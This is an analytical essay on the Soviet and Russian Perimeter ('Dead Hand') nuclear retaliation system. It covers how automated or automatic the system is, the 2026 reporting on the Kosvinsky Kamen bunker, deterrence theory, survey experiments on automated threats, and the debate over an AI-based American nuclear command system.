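# The Dead Hand (Perimeter) system in the debate over automated nuclear command

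## What Perimeter is and how much of it is automatic

Perimeter is a Soviet, and now Russian, system for sending a launch order to nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Its best-known components are missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the order as they fly over the country. In the West it is called Dead Hand, and popular accounts often describe it as a machine that would decide on nuclear retaliation by itself. In 2019 the American defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin cited it to argue that the United States may need nuclear command based on artificial intelligence. Their critics cite it as a warning. Both sides make assumptions about what Perimeter does without people, and there is little evidence for any of them.

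Nuclear weapons are of little use to a state that cannot tell when an attack has begun or get an order to its forces. In *Command and Control of Nuclear War*, a *Scientific American* article, the physicist Ash Carter (1985), later US secretary of defence, wrote that besides weapons, a superpower needs the means to know what is happening in a crisis or war, to let legitimate authorities decide, and to have their orders carried out "precisely and faithfully". Specialists now call these means nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. NC3 consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces.

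NC3 is also a target. In a decapitation strike, the attacker aims at the leaders who could order retaliation, or at their links to the forces, hoping that the surviving missiles will never receive a launch order. One answer is launch on warning, which means striking back on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The leaders are still alive to give the order, but they have only minutes to judge evidence that may be false. The other answer is retaliation after ride-out, which means striking back only after enemy warheads have exploded. This removes doubt about whether the attack is real, but the command system has to keep working after nuclear weapons have hit its main centres, and Perimeter exists to meet that requirement.

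The Soviet Union prepared for both ride-out and launch on warning, but it is a little unclear how central ride-out was to its planning. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst who runs a long-standing research project on Russia's nuclear forces, calls ride-out the primary mode of Soviet operations since the early 1970s, and his *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) treats the whole command system as built around it. But *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in his earlier book on those forces, names launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine.

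### From warning to launch

Nearly everything published about the procedure comes from a few open sources. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says in a note that there is "almost no information about the Russian command and control system". The chapter draws mainly on the American analyst Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. The account below is therefore a reconstruction, though a fairly stable one.

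The sequence begins when satellites detect the launch of ballistic missiles, which ground radars confirm by tracking them. The early-warning centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the air defence command post and to the General Staff, the highest military body, where duty officers judge whether it is credible. If the number of indications passes a threshold, the signal may go to the top of the system automatically. Terminals then show senior officers the likely scale of the attack and where the warheads would land.

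The Russian president, as supreme commander, can now issue the preliminary command. It connects the command network so that a launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons can pass through, but it does not itself launch anything. Without it, probably no launch order could go out. Only the president can give the preliminary command, and he can also do so early in a crisis, before anyone has fired a missile.

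If the leaders survive and choose to retaliate, their order goes down the normal chain through the General Staff. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher and former Soviet air force officer, reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", and that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of them.

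The fallback applies when no such order comes. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the central command post or a reserve one can then launch with its own codes if three conditions hold. Its equipment must confirm that contact with the supreme commander has been lost. Detectors must register nuclear explosions on national territory from seismic signals and other effects. And the supreme commander must have authorised such retaliation beforehand, most probably at the same time as the preliminary command. Officers in a protected command post would then make the final decision.

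Once they have given the order, machines do almost all the rest. The command missiles take off and transmit the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes over the areas where the nuclear missiles are based. Surviving silo missiles receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews. Later versions of the system can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. The command missiles have changed with the rest of the arsenal. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) lists four models: the first based on a silo-launched intercontinental missile, then two mobile ones, Gorn and Sirena, and a successor, Sirena-M, that Russia planned to have by 2025.

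### Two pairs of terms

Much of the confusion about the Dead Hand comes from loose use of names. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the command missiles and the equipment that controls them, which make up only one of many channels for delivering a launch order. He uses "Dead Hand" for the general Soviet approach to command, which includes the reserve command posts, the backup links, and the rule that lets a command post act when the leadership has fallen silent, so a claim that is true of the Dead Hand may not be true of Perimeter.

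In automated mode, machines gather and pass on information, but a person gives the final launch order. In automatic mode, once someone has switched the system on, it launches when set conditions are met, with no further human decision. English-language writers often use the two words interchangeably, and even Podvig at one point writes "automated" for a mode with "no further human input". The sequence above is automated. Removing just the officers' decision in the protected command post would make it automatic, and the argument over whether Perimeter is a doomsday machine is about that decision.

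### The 1984 test and Blair's disclosure

In the 1960s, the Soviet General Staff would have sent a launch order to missile units over the military's general-purpose communication network (Podvig, 2025). The Soviet Union began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, after its planners had come to fear that a decapitation strike would prevent a launch order from reaching those units.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the whole chain. US intelligence tracked two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) wrote in the *New York Times* article "Russia's Doomsday Weapons" that the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, had sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. (Fail-deadly, the reverse of fail-safe, means that loss of control leads to retaliation.) The message contained part of the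 unlocking codes and allowed the station to act on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

Perimeter entered combat service in January 1985, according to Khodorkovsky, though Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website.

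Blair was a good source. According to The Independent, he had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and a Pentagon official before he joined the Brookings Institution. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and US officials had confirmed key details. But his article was unclear on the most important point, how much of the system was automatic. He wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. He also wrote that a small team had to be present at the radio station "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", with everything else "totally automated". A reader would assume that the team followed a procedure and had no say in whether to launch.

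Yarynich, whom Khodorkovsky identifies as Blair's source, later corrected this impression. Part of the system was automatic, since other missiles would carry out the command missiles' signal without human action, but officers in the protected command post would make the final decision. His correction deserves more weight than the many retellings of the original story, because he was an insider and the story partly relied on his knowledge, but it was less widely repeated. In 2009, when a magazine article and two books brought Perimeter to a wide audience, a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009) introduced the system with a clip from *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film about a Soviet doomsday device, and called it "a doomsday machine of sorts".

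Blair did not regard the Soviet arrangement as unique. He wrote that American commanders had long held authority to order nuclear retaliation under much the same conditions, when they had lost contact with national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions at home. Giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions is called pre-delegation. By Yarynich's account, the Soviet fallback was also a form of pre-delegation, though it involved more machinery.

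Russian officials have confirmed little about Perimeter. In 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, General Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin cites that interview and adds that the system's characteristics remain unknown. He also repeats, as "unconfirmed information", a claim that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software. No document or named witness supports that claim. The system in the published descriptions wouldn't need such software, because sensors and fixed rules are enough to check whether a link is dead and whether detectors have registered an explosion.

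### Plans for an automatic version

Soviet designers considered a version that would launch without the officers. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an original plan in which the supreme commander could activate Perimeter's command post at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a certain time, the command missiles would launch automatically. The countdown would have allowed a leader who doubted a warning to delay the decision, cancel if the alarm proved false, and still be sure of retaliation if he died in the meantime. The Soviet Union rejected this version because of the risk that nobody could stop the process once it had started, and by all indications never deployed it.

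The idea still had support after the decision. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry, wrote an internal memorandum on how to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained, among other things, that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis, had not received adequate attention. Podvig published the document in 2006 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, and drew attention to Belyakov's parenthesis "with a notification to the adversary", which matters because the system could deter an adversary only if the adversary knew about it.

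This memorandum is the strongest piece of evidence in the dispute, because it is a Soviet document and its author had no outside audience to impress. If a senior official was complaining in 1985 that others were neglecting the proposal, the Soviet Union was almost certainly not running its forces that way at the time. But the memorandum is not evidence about how the Soviet Union ran them in its remaining six years, or how Russia has run them since.

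Podvig's position has changed. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union "never built this automatic Doomsday Machine", and told a reader in the comments that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that a capability to work in automatic mode had existed "back in the 1980s as well". These statements can be partly reconciled, because the earlier ones concern Perimeter as a communication channel and the later one concerns the command system as a whole. A system can also have an automatic mode that nobody uses, and Podvig still holds, based on the Belyakov memorandum, that the Soviet military did not operate the system automatically. But the statements are not fully consistent, and he cites no document for the 1980s capability. He seems to reason that if equipment can check all the conditions for launch, nothing technical requires a person to check them.

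### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

The question returned to the news on 26 September 2026, when the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, jointly published an investigation of a command bunker in the northern Urals. The bunker is inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen, and the Russian military calls it Object 1335. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the reporters copied more than two million military procurement documents from a public database over many months of 2024. They used scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, while the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access.

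The documents record orders for the site from 2018 to 2024. NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to 'Dead Hand' nuclear command system* (2026) lists the totals:

- at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, about three times the weight of the Eiffel Tower's metal frame;
- at least 56,500 tonnes of cement;
- around 600 kilometres of electrical cable;
- 182 ventilation units, along with filters against chemical and biological agents and radioactive dust;
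- refrigeration equipment of about 5 megawatts, the kind of capacity that banks of transmitters and computers would need.

Construction records show at least 24 underground spaces, and the main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits. Russia's years of work to enlarge and harden a command bunker here are about as well documented as anything in this field.

The evidence linking the bunker to Perimeter is different and weaker, and comes chiefly from articles by Russian officers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes these articles. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. In 2025 a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation.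 Both statements are specific, come from people in a position to know, and support each other. They do not reveal what each part of the complex does, and the Times acknowledges that its reporters could not confirm this, according to BFM.ru (2026), a Russian business news site. BFM.ru also quotes Arbatov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who regards foreign press accounts of the system as mostly conjecture.

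The evidence does not support the further claim that Russia "reactivated" the system. Danwatch reports that military analysts had believed the site dormant for decades. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford University, told the outlet that the simplest explanation was that Russia was "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". Podvig, whom the Dossier Center had interviewed for its own article, replied within days that nobody can reactivate a system that "has never been deactivated". His best evidence was a photograph, found by the Dossier Center, of a poster on the history of the military unit at the site. According to the poster, the first proposals date from 1975–1980, construction began in 1982, and work continues to the present day. Earlier accounts are consistent with this. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was lavishing resources on modernising the system, and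 in 2011 Karakayev described it as on duty. Podvig accepts that the upgrade was significant and probably added capabilities. He sees no sign that it changed the bunker's function as one of many reserve command posts, and he considers it normal for a nuclear power to want a command system that can survive an attack.

### Khalin's claim

The investigation's most striking evidence comes from Khalin, who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in *Veteran Missileman*, a newspaper for former members of the rocket forces, that the upgraded system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". In 2026 he wrote again of a "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

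Khalin chose his words as an engineer would, and his contrast between the two modes makes a mistranslation unlikely. Still, he is one witness writing about a project he led, and no published document confirms his claim. Russia also benefits if its adversaries believe the claim, whether or not it is true. Khalin describes what the equipment can do, but he does not claim that Russia keeps it in automatic mode. Russia's leaders would still have to switch that mode on, and whether they have ever done so, or plan to in a crisis, is guesswork.

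Khodorkovsky calls the difference between the two modes enormous, because an officer can hesitate, question the information and check it again. Podvig doubts that the difference matters much at this point in the chain, and worries more about automation at the early-warning stage. If the rule is to launch when certain conditions are met, he asks, does it matter whether an operator deep inside a mountain turns a key on seeing a red light, or the signal goes straight to the circuit?

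The officer's discretion appears to matter only if the conditions are met by something other than a decapitation strike, such as a single accidental explosion combined with a communications failure, and he is willing to doubt his instruments. Soviet officers sometimes did doubt what they were told. Yarynich recorded that the Rocket Forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command by mistake, an incident Khodorkovsky places in the 1970s. Only one missile division carried out the procedure and raised its readiness; the others recognised an error. But those officers were judging a strange order when no bombs had fallen, whereas the officer under the mountain would be deciding after his instruments had registered nuclear explosions and with nobody above him answering.

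## Why a state might want guaranteed retaliation, and what it risks

Engineers usually design dangerous machinery to be fail-safe, so that a fault leaves it in a harmless state. A train's air brakes, for example, come on when the air line bursts. Many safeguards on nuclear weapons follow the same rule, so a missile stays in its silo if the unlocking codes do not arrive. A decapitation strike can exploit this by preventing the codes from being sent. A fail-deadly system reverses the rule, so that the loss of control or command leads to retaliation.

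The owners of a nuclear force want it always to launch on a valid order and never to launch without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the "always-never dilemma" and thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* Any nuclear force therefore has to compromise between them. A fail-deadly arrangement accepts a greater risk of launch without a valid order in exchange for greater certainty that the force will launch when ordered.

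### Who decides when command is lost

The American strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine could kill everyone on earth, and a computer connected to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. The people who wrote the program would have made the decision to fire in advance. This goes further than the definition of fail-deadly requires, since the machine would fire even if the president were alive, in touch with his forces and trying to stop it. Kahn opposed building it because a single failure would kill too many people.

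Britain relies on "letters of last resort" rather than a machine. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, and a commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the choice to the commander. The decision therefore belongs either to a prime minister who is probably dead or to the commander. The arrangement is fail-deadly only in some cases, and an enemy cannot know in advance whether Britain would retaliate.

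American pre-delegation allowed a senior military commander who lost contact with the president to decide whether to retaliate. Blair dated these arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed that they were still in effect in 1993.

Perimeter in automated mode is close to the American arrangement, since officers in the protected command post decide whether to retaliate. In automatic mode, nobody makes that decision once the system is on, which is much closer to Kahn's machine, though the system still would not launch while it could reach the leadership. A state can thus have a fail-deadly arrangement without computers, and adding them does not necessarily remove the person who decides.

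### The commitment argument

Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, retaliating cannot save it and may provoke a second strike if the attacker has weapons in reserve. An attacker might therefore hope that surviving leaders would not retaliate.

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling studied how to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also harm the person making it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe, since both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, which raises the risk of a slip for both, and the other climber may give in to end that risk. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In a game of chicken, where two cars head for each other and the first driver to swerve loses, a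 driver can go further and throw his steering wheel out of the window. He can then no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash.

An automatic launch system would be like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, argue that computers "do not care" whether using nuclear weapons would be irrational or ruinous, unless someone programs them to. A threat too destructive for a leader to carry out becomes believable once the leader no longer has the choice. They concede that people would still have to design the system and turn it on, and might keep a way to override it. The leader would therefore still make the decision, but earlier, while the consequences are hypothetical.

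The case for guaranteed retaliation is weaker than it first looks. An attacker who hopes to escape punishment could be relying on the victim being unable to order a response or unwilling to do so. Perimeter's automated mode preserves the ability to respond, but only a fully automatic mode, with no human decision, removes the need for willingness. It is hard to imagine a government staking its survival on the hope that its victim would see no point in revenge. Most of the deterrent value of a dead hand therefore probably comes from preserving the ability to respond, which does not require taking the choice away from people.

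### The self-restraint argument

Some former Soviet officials gave a different account of Perimeter's purpose. The journalist Nicholas Thompson reported it in *Wired* in 2009, and said in an NPR interview carried by KPBS that the system "was built to deter the Soviet Union". On this account, Perimeter reduced the danger of a false warning. Soviet leaders might mistake a flock of geese on radar for an American strike and believe they had ten minutes to retaliate before they died. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait to see whether anything exploded. Thompson thought that the system had, overall, made the world safer.

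The argument fits what is known of Soviet procedure. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the preliminary command did not launch anything, so the bar for issuing it was not prohibitively high. A worried leader could issue it and then wait for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack. A Soviet specialist told Podvig in an interview that the leaders might even have left a single explosion unanswered, assuming it was an accident.

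One document suggests that the Soviet military also expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who believes that enough launchers will survive to retaliate has less reason to fire early.

But the figures also suggest that Perimeter was only one reason for Soviet patience. Hardened silos, several reserve command posts and a modest list of targets made it easier to wait. Launch on warning was also extremely risky, because Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter was nearing service, the Soviet Union also began working towards launching its missiles while an attack was still under way. Its leaders would still have waited for the first explosions, but its planners evidently did not want to wait much longer.

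In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation analysis, Barrett gives a slightly different version, in which it was the generals who had to trust the system enough to accept it as an alternative to a pre-emptive attack or launch on warning. He also cites Blair for a Western school of thought that considers a dead hand less dangerous than launch on warning. In both versions the benefit depends on the leaders' confidence, because a system they distrusted would not give them more time to decide, however well it worked.

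### The problem of secrecy

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. Thompson noted that George Shultz, the American secretary of state when the system entered service, did not know about it, and neither did the Soviet Union's own arms negotiators. The commitment argument therefore cannot explain what Perimeter achieved in the Cold War, because a commitment deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. The secrecy does not undermine the self-restraint argument, which requires only that Soviet leaders knew about the system.

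The secrecy does not show that self-restraint was the purpose all along. Thompson himself offered two other explanations: the Soviet state was secretive about nearly everything, and an enemy who knew about the system might find a way to disable or trick it. Podvig's account supports the first, since the Soviet Union never tried to explain any of its command procedures to the United States, even those that would have been reassuring. He doubts that the Americans would have believed an explanation anyway, given how sceptically they received the Soviet pledge in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

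The insiders also disagreed with one another. Yarynich, who had the job of getting Perimeter to work, once told the journalist David Hoffman that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity", because such a system deterred only an adversary who knew about it. Hoffman recalled the remark in an obituary carried by West Hawaii Today (2012). Belyakov suggested notifying the adversary in his 1985 memorandum, which implies the same purpose. So at least two well-placed people thought of the system, or of its proposed automatic version, as a deterrent to the United States. The testimony for self-restraint came mostly from interviews after the Cold War, when former officials had some reason to present their work as a safety measure. Perimeter could plausibly have made Soviet leaders more patient, but it is much less certain that they built it for that reason.

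Perimeter is no longer secret, and a state that built a similar system today could announce it. But it would have difficulty convincing others that the system was automatic, because the automation is in software, which is hard to demonstrate before a war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green compare a state that can't show its system is automatic to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. He can't steer, and the other driver doesn't know. The state likewise carries all the risk of an automatic system and gets no deterrence in return.

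A state could also bluff by announcing a system it had not built. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect the possibility of bluffing to make real announcements harder to believe, especially as no government would hand over the source code for inspection. They add that a reasonable suspicion that the system exists and is switched on might be enough to make an adversary more cautious.

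### Testing automated threats on MPs and the public

There is no historical record of a state using an automatic launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They published the results in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), and the 2025 preprint, *Out of the Loop*, has fuller figures for some comparisons.

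The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. The researchers compared three forms of the warning:

- an ambiguous threat, which did not mention nuclear weapons;
- an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries, with the decision left to Putin;
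- the same explicit threat, except that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically on detecting NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In the first study, 800 British adults read the ambiguous version and then one of the two explicit ones. The second study, of about 1,060 adults, was a harder test because it dropped a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In the third, 117 members of the British parliament read all three versions. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

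| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

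Automation had some effect in every study, but the effect varied. In both studies of the public, people found the automated threat more believable, but it made them clearly less willing to defend Estonia only in the first, where the share "strongly opposed" to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The MPs were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated, even though they did not think nuclear use any more likely.

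That result fits poorly with the commitment argument, which holds that automation works by making the threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an unprecedented automatic threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for retreat. Even in the first public study, greater belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down.

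Among the MPs, making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. Their opposition to crossing the line, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.39 points when an explicit threat under Putin's control replaced the ambiguous one, and by another 0.18 when the explicit threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest".

A leader may not want a weapon that his own people expect to go off by mistake. But the same fear could also make the weapon more attractive to him, because an opponent who expects an accident has one more reason to give way, as Schelling's climber does when his partner steps towards the edge.

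These experiments test coercion by an aggressor, so they apply poorly to a dead hand, which is meant to deter a nuclear first strike. Putin's threat in the scenario is hard to believe because he would be starting a nuclear war over a conventional one, which leaves automation a lot of room to make the threat more credible. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on one's own country is already believable. The triggers also differ. The imagined Russian system reacts to aircraft and missiles on its sensors, while Perimeter's conditions include nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership. Finally, respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was on, something a real government would have to prove.

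### When automation lowers the total risk

Both arguments for a dead hand are about reducing the chance of one kind of nuclear war. But the system could also start another kind, by launching when there has been no attack. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the reduction compares with the added risk.

Suppose that in a serious crisis, the chance of an enemy nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 without automation and 1 in 2,000 with it. Automation has then removed a risk of 1 in 2,000. If the chance of a false launch by the system during the same crisis is below 1 in 2,000, the total risk of nuclear war falls. If it is above that, the total rises, even though the system has halved the chance of attack. In general, where *p* is the chance of attack without the system, *q* the chance with it and *f* the chance of a false launch, automation helps only if *f* is smaller than *p*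 − *q*. (This ignores the tiny chance of both happening in one crisis.)

The result depends heavily on how much the system deters. If it cuts the chance of attack only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100, the false launch rate has to be below 1 in 11,000. A secret system deters nobody, so *p* and *q* are equal, and its benefit has to come from making leaders feel able to wait when they receive a warning. Suppose this reduces the chance that they launch by mistake on a false warning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. The system is then worth having if its own false launch rate is below 3 in 4,000.

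Nobody knows the real value of *f*. Podvig reports that Soviet designers required the probability of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That standard covers people or faults getting around the system, but not a system that works as designed and is wrong about what has happened.

Barrett sets out how that could happen. Russia would have to perceive a crisis and activate the system, the system would have to register both an apparent nuclear explosion and a loss of communications, and the operator would have to let the launch proceed. The explosion might be a terrorist bomb, an attack by a third country or even a meteorite. Asteroids explode in the atmosphere with the force of at least a kiloton of TNT about eight times a year, though very few explode near Moscow. Communications might fail because of a cyberattack or a technical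 fault.

The conditions for launch are not independent, so multiplying their small probabilities understates the chance that all of them will be met. In Barrett's example, a terrorist bomb in the Moscow region meets two conditions at once by setting off the detectors and cutting the bunker's links to headquarters. The crisis that led Russia to switch the system on has already overloaded its communications. The only remaining safeguard is the officer, who has an hour to decide and no other information, and automatic mode would remove even that safeguard.

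The risk also depends on how long the system stays on. Most of the benefit comes in a crisis, when an attack is most likely, but a false launch is possible whenever the system is active. Barrett notes that if Russia kept it on in quiet periods, some risk would remain even without crises.

States will also differ in how much they gain. One that doubts its forces or leaders would survive a first strike may see a large difference between *p* and *q*, and accept a value of *f* that others would find reckless. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green predict that the less secure a country feels about its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find automation. They place the United States at the other end of the scale and say it would probably prefer to keep its existing systems.

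## Lowther and McGiffin's case for an American Dead Hand, and the replies

In August 2019 the defence website War on the Rocks published Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). The two had recently designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, and the work had left them worried that American NC3 was too slow. Their argument runs as follows:

1. New Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time American leaders have to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct their forces to carry it out. A president may have six minutes at most.
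2. American NC3 dates from the Cold War and may not work fast enough in that time.
3. Deterrence needs an enemy who expects the United States to detect any attack and answer it with a devastating one.
4. The United States could build a more robust second strike, attack first when it sees the enemy preparing, or put the enemy under equal time pressure, but each of these remedies has serious drawbacks.
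5. The United States may therefore need artificial intelligence that detects an attack, selects a response the president approved beforehand, and directs the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, but that artificial intelligence is "no panacea" and its failures are "numerous". Whether the country built one or chose another remedy, they wrote, "is not our primary concern". They were more concerned that neither the government's plan to modernise the nuclear arsenal nor the plan's opponents had properly accounted for shrinking decision time.

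Critics paid little attention to the hedges. In *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Matt Field (2019) wrote that Lowther and McGiffin "clearly appear to favor" artificial intelligence over the alternatives. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man and that the original article's title was only meant to draw readers to a neglected subject. Field's reading is still fair, because artificial intelligence is the only remedy that the original article describes as able to "overcome" the problem.

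### Where the six minutes come from

Lowther and McGiffin call the problem attack-time compression and acknowledge that it is old. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. An intercontinental missile needed about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile about 15. American NC3 adapted each time. Lowther and McGiffin doubt it can adapt again to hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and to stealthy cruise missiles, which radar may not pick up.

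Lowther and McGiffin cite an estimate by Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. Later in the article, they treat six minutes as the most time a president might have to decide. The president would have less, because sensors must first detect the missile and officers must assess the data.

But the figure also assumes a launch close to the target. At Mach 5 a missile covers roughly 550 to 600 kilometres in six minutes, so only a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the American coast could hit Washington that quickly. US Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska is more than twice that distance from the sea, so the same missile would need over ten minutes to reach it. Lowther and McGiffin also note that these missiles were still in development in 2019.

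In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply on the same website, Luke O'Brien (2019) argued that the new weapons had not changed the strategic balance. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile and glides to its target on an unpredictable path. O'Brien writes that over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so the president would have more time to respond but less idea of where it would land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports but could hardly reach leaders in Washington. Cruise missiles from submarines off the coast could hit the capital with little warning, but that was already true in the Cold War, when dozens of Soviet attack submarines might have carried them. The United States responded then by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile sites.

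Lowther did not address these points in October, saying only that he disagreed with people who saw no substantial threat. He could have replied that hypersonic missiles off the coast would be a new danger, because they cover in six minutes a distance that takes a subsonic cruise missile around 40. Stealthy cruise missiles pose a different problem, which faster decisions would not solve, because a machine cannot react to a missile that the sensors miss.

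In *'Skynet' Revisited*, an Arms Control Today article, Michael Klare (2020) accepts more of the time argument. He writes that some new missiles have flight times as short as five minutes, and that many could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Leaders would have even less time to decide because they would have to determine which kind of warhead a missile carried as well as whether it was coming. But radar cannot tell the two kinds apart, which also makes sensor evidence a worse basis for nuclear retaliation.

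### Fast retaliation and certain retaliation

American NC3 has a "thick line" of communications for peacetime and a "thin line" that should survive an attack. Lowther fears that both could fail before the president, who may have only a few minutes, can assess the attack, consider the options and give an order. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because little of the relevant analysis is public. He cites one of the few unclassified studies, by David Deptula, William LaPlante and Robert Haddick, which found that NC3 had been neglected and needed large-scale modernisation. The United States had already started that work. Klare reports that the Pentagon requested $7 billion for NC3 in the 2021 fiscal year, and that the Congressional Budget Office estimated a cost of $77 billion over ten years. Neglect is a good reason to repair the system, but not to have a machine make the decision.

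Deterrence also does not require fast retaliation. An enemy who is certain that American submarines will destroy his cities tomorrow has about as much reason to hold back as one who expects it within six minutes. Horowitz told Field in 2019 that the United States can probably absorb some changes in the speed of attack as long as it can count on a second strike. O'Brien points out that some missile submarines are always at sea. Speed makes retaliation more certain only if an attack could destroy enough of the force, or of its command, to put retaliation in doubt.

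Lowther and McGiffin partly answer this by arguing that deterrence also depends on an enemy believing he cannot stop the United States from commanding its forces, and that a submarine that never receives an order may never fire. But Perimeter addresses that problem without having a machine judge an attack before impact. Despite their paper's title, Lowther and McGiffin do not list such a backup as a separate option. It would fit best under their first alternative, a more robust second strike.

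### The three other remedies

For that option, Lowther and McGiffin suggest putting new intercontinental missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos. This would radically change a modernisation plan priced at $494 billion over ten years. It would also mean accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to weapons and NC3.

The deaths are a weak objection, because Lowther and McGiffin's own proposal would not prevent them. Retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight. At best it destroys weapons the enemy has held back. Any system the United States builds would save American lives mainly by deterring an attack.

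The cost and the loss of the leadership are more serious objections, but O'Brien suggests cheaper remedies. The United States could build more mobile command posts, duplicate its infrastructure, and give its submarines letters of last resort, as Britain does. It could also restore mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft, so that the president could command from the air for longer. Refuelling would do little in a six-minute attack, since the president would first have to reach the aircraft, but the letters would work however quickly Washington fell. Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend stronger second-strike forces.

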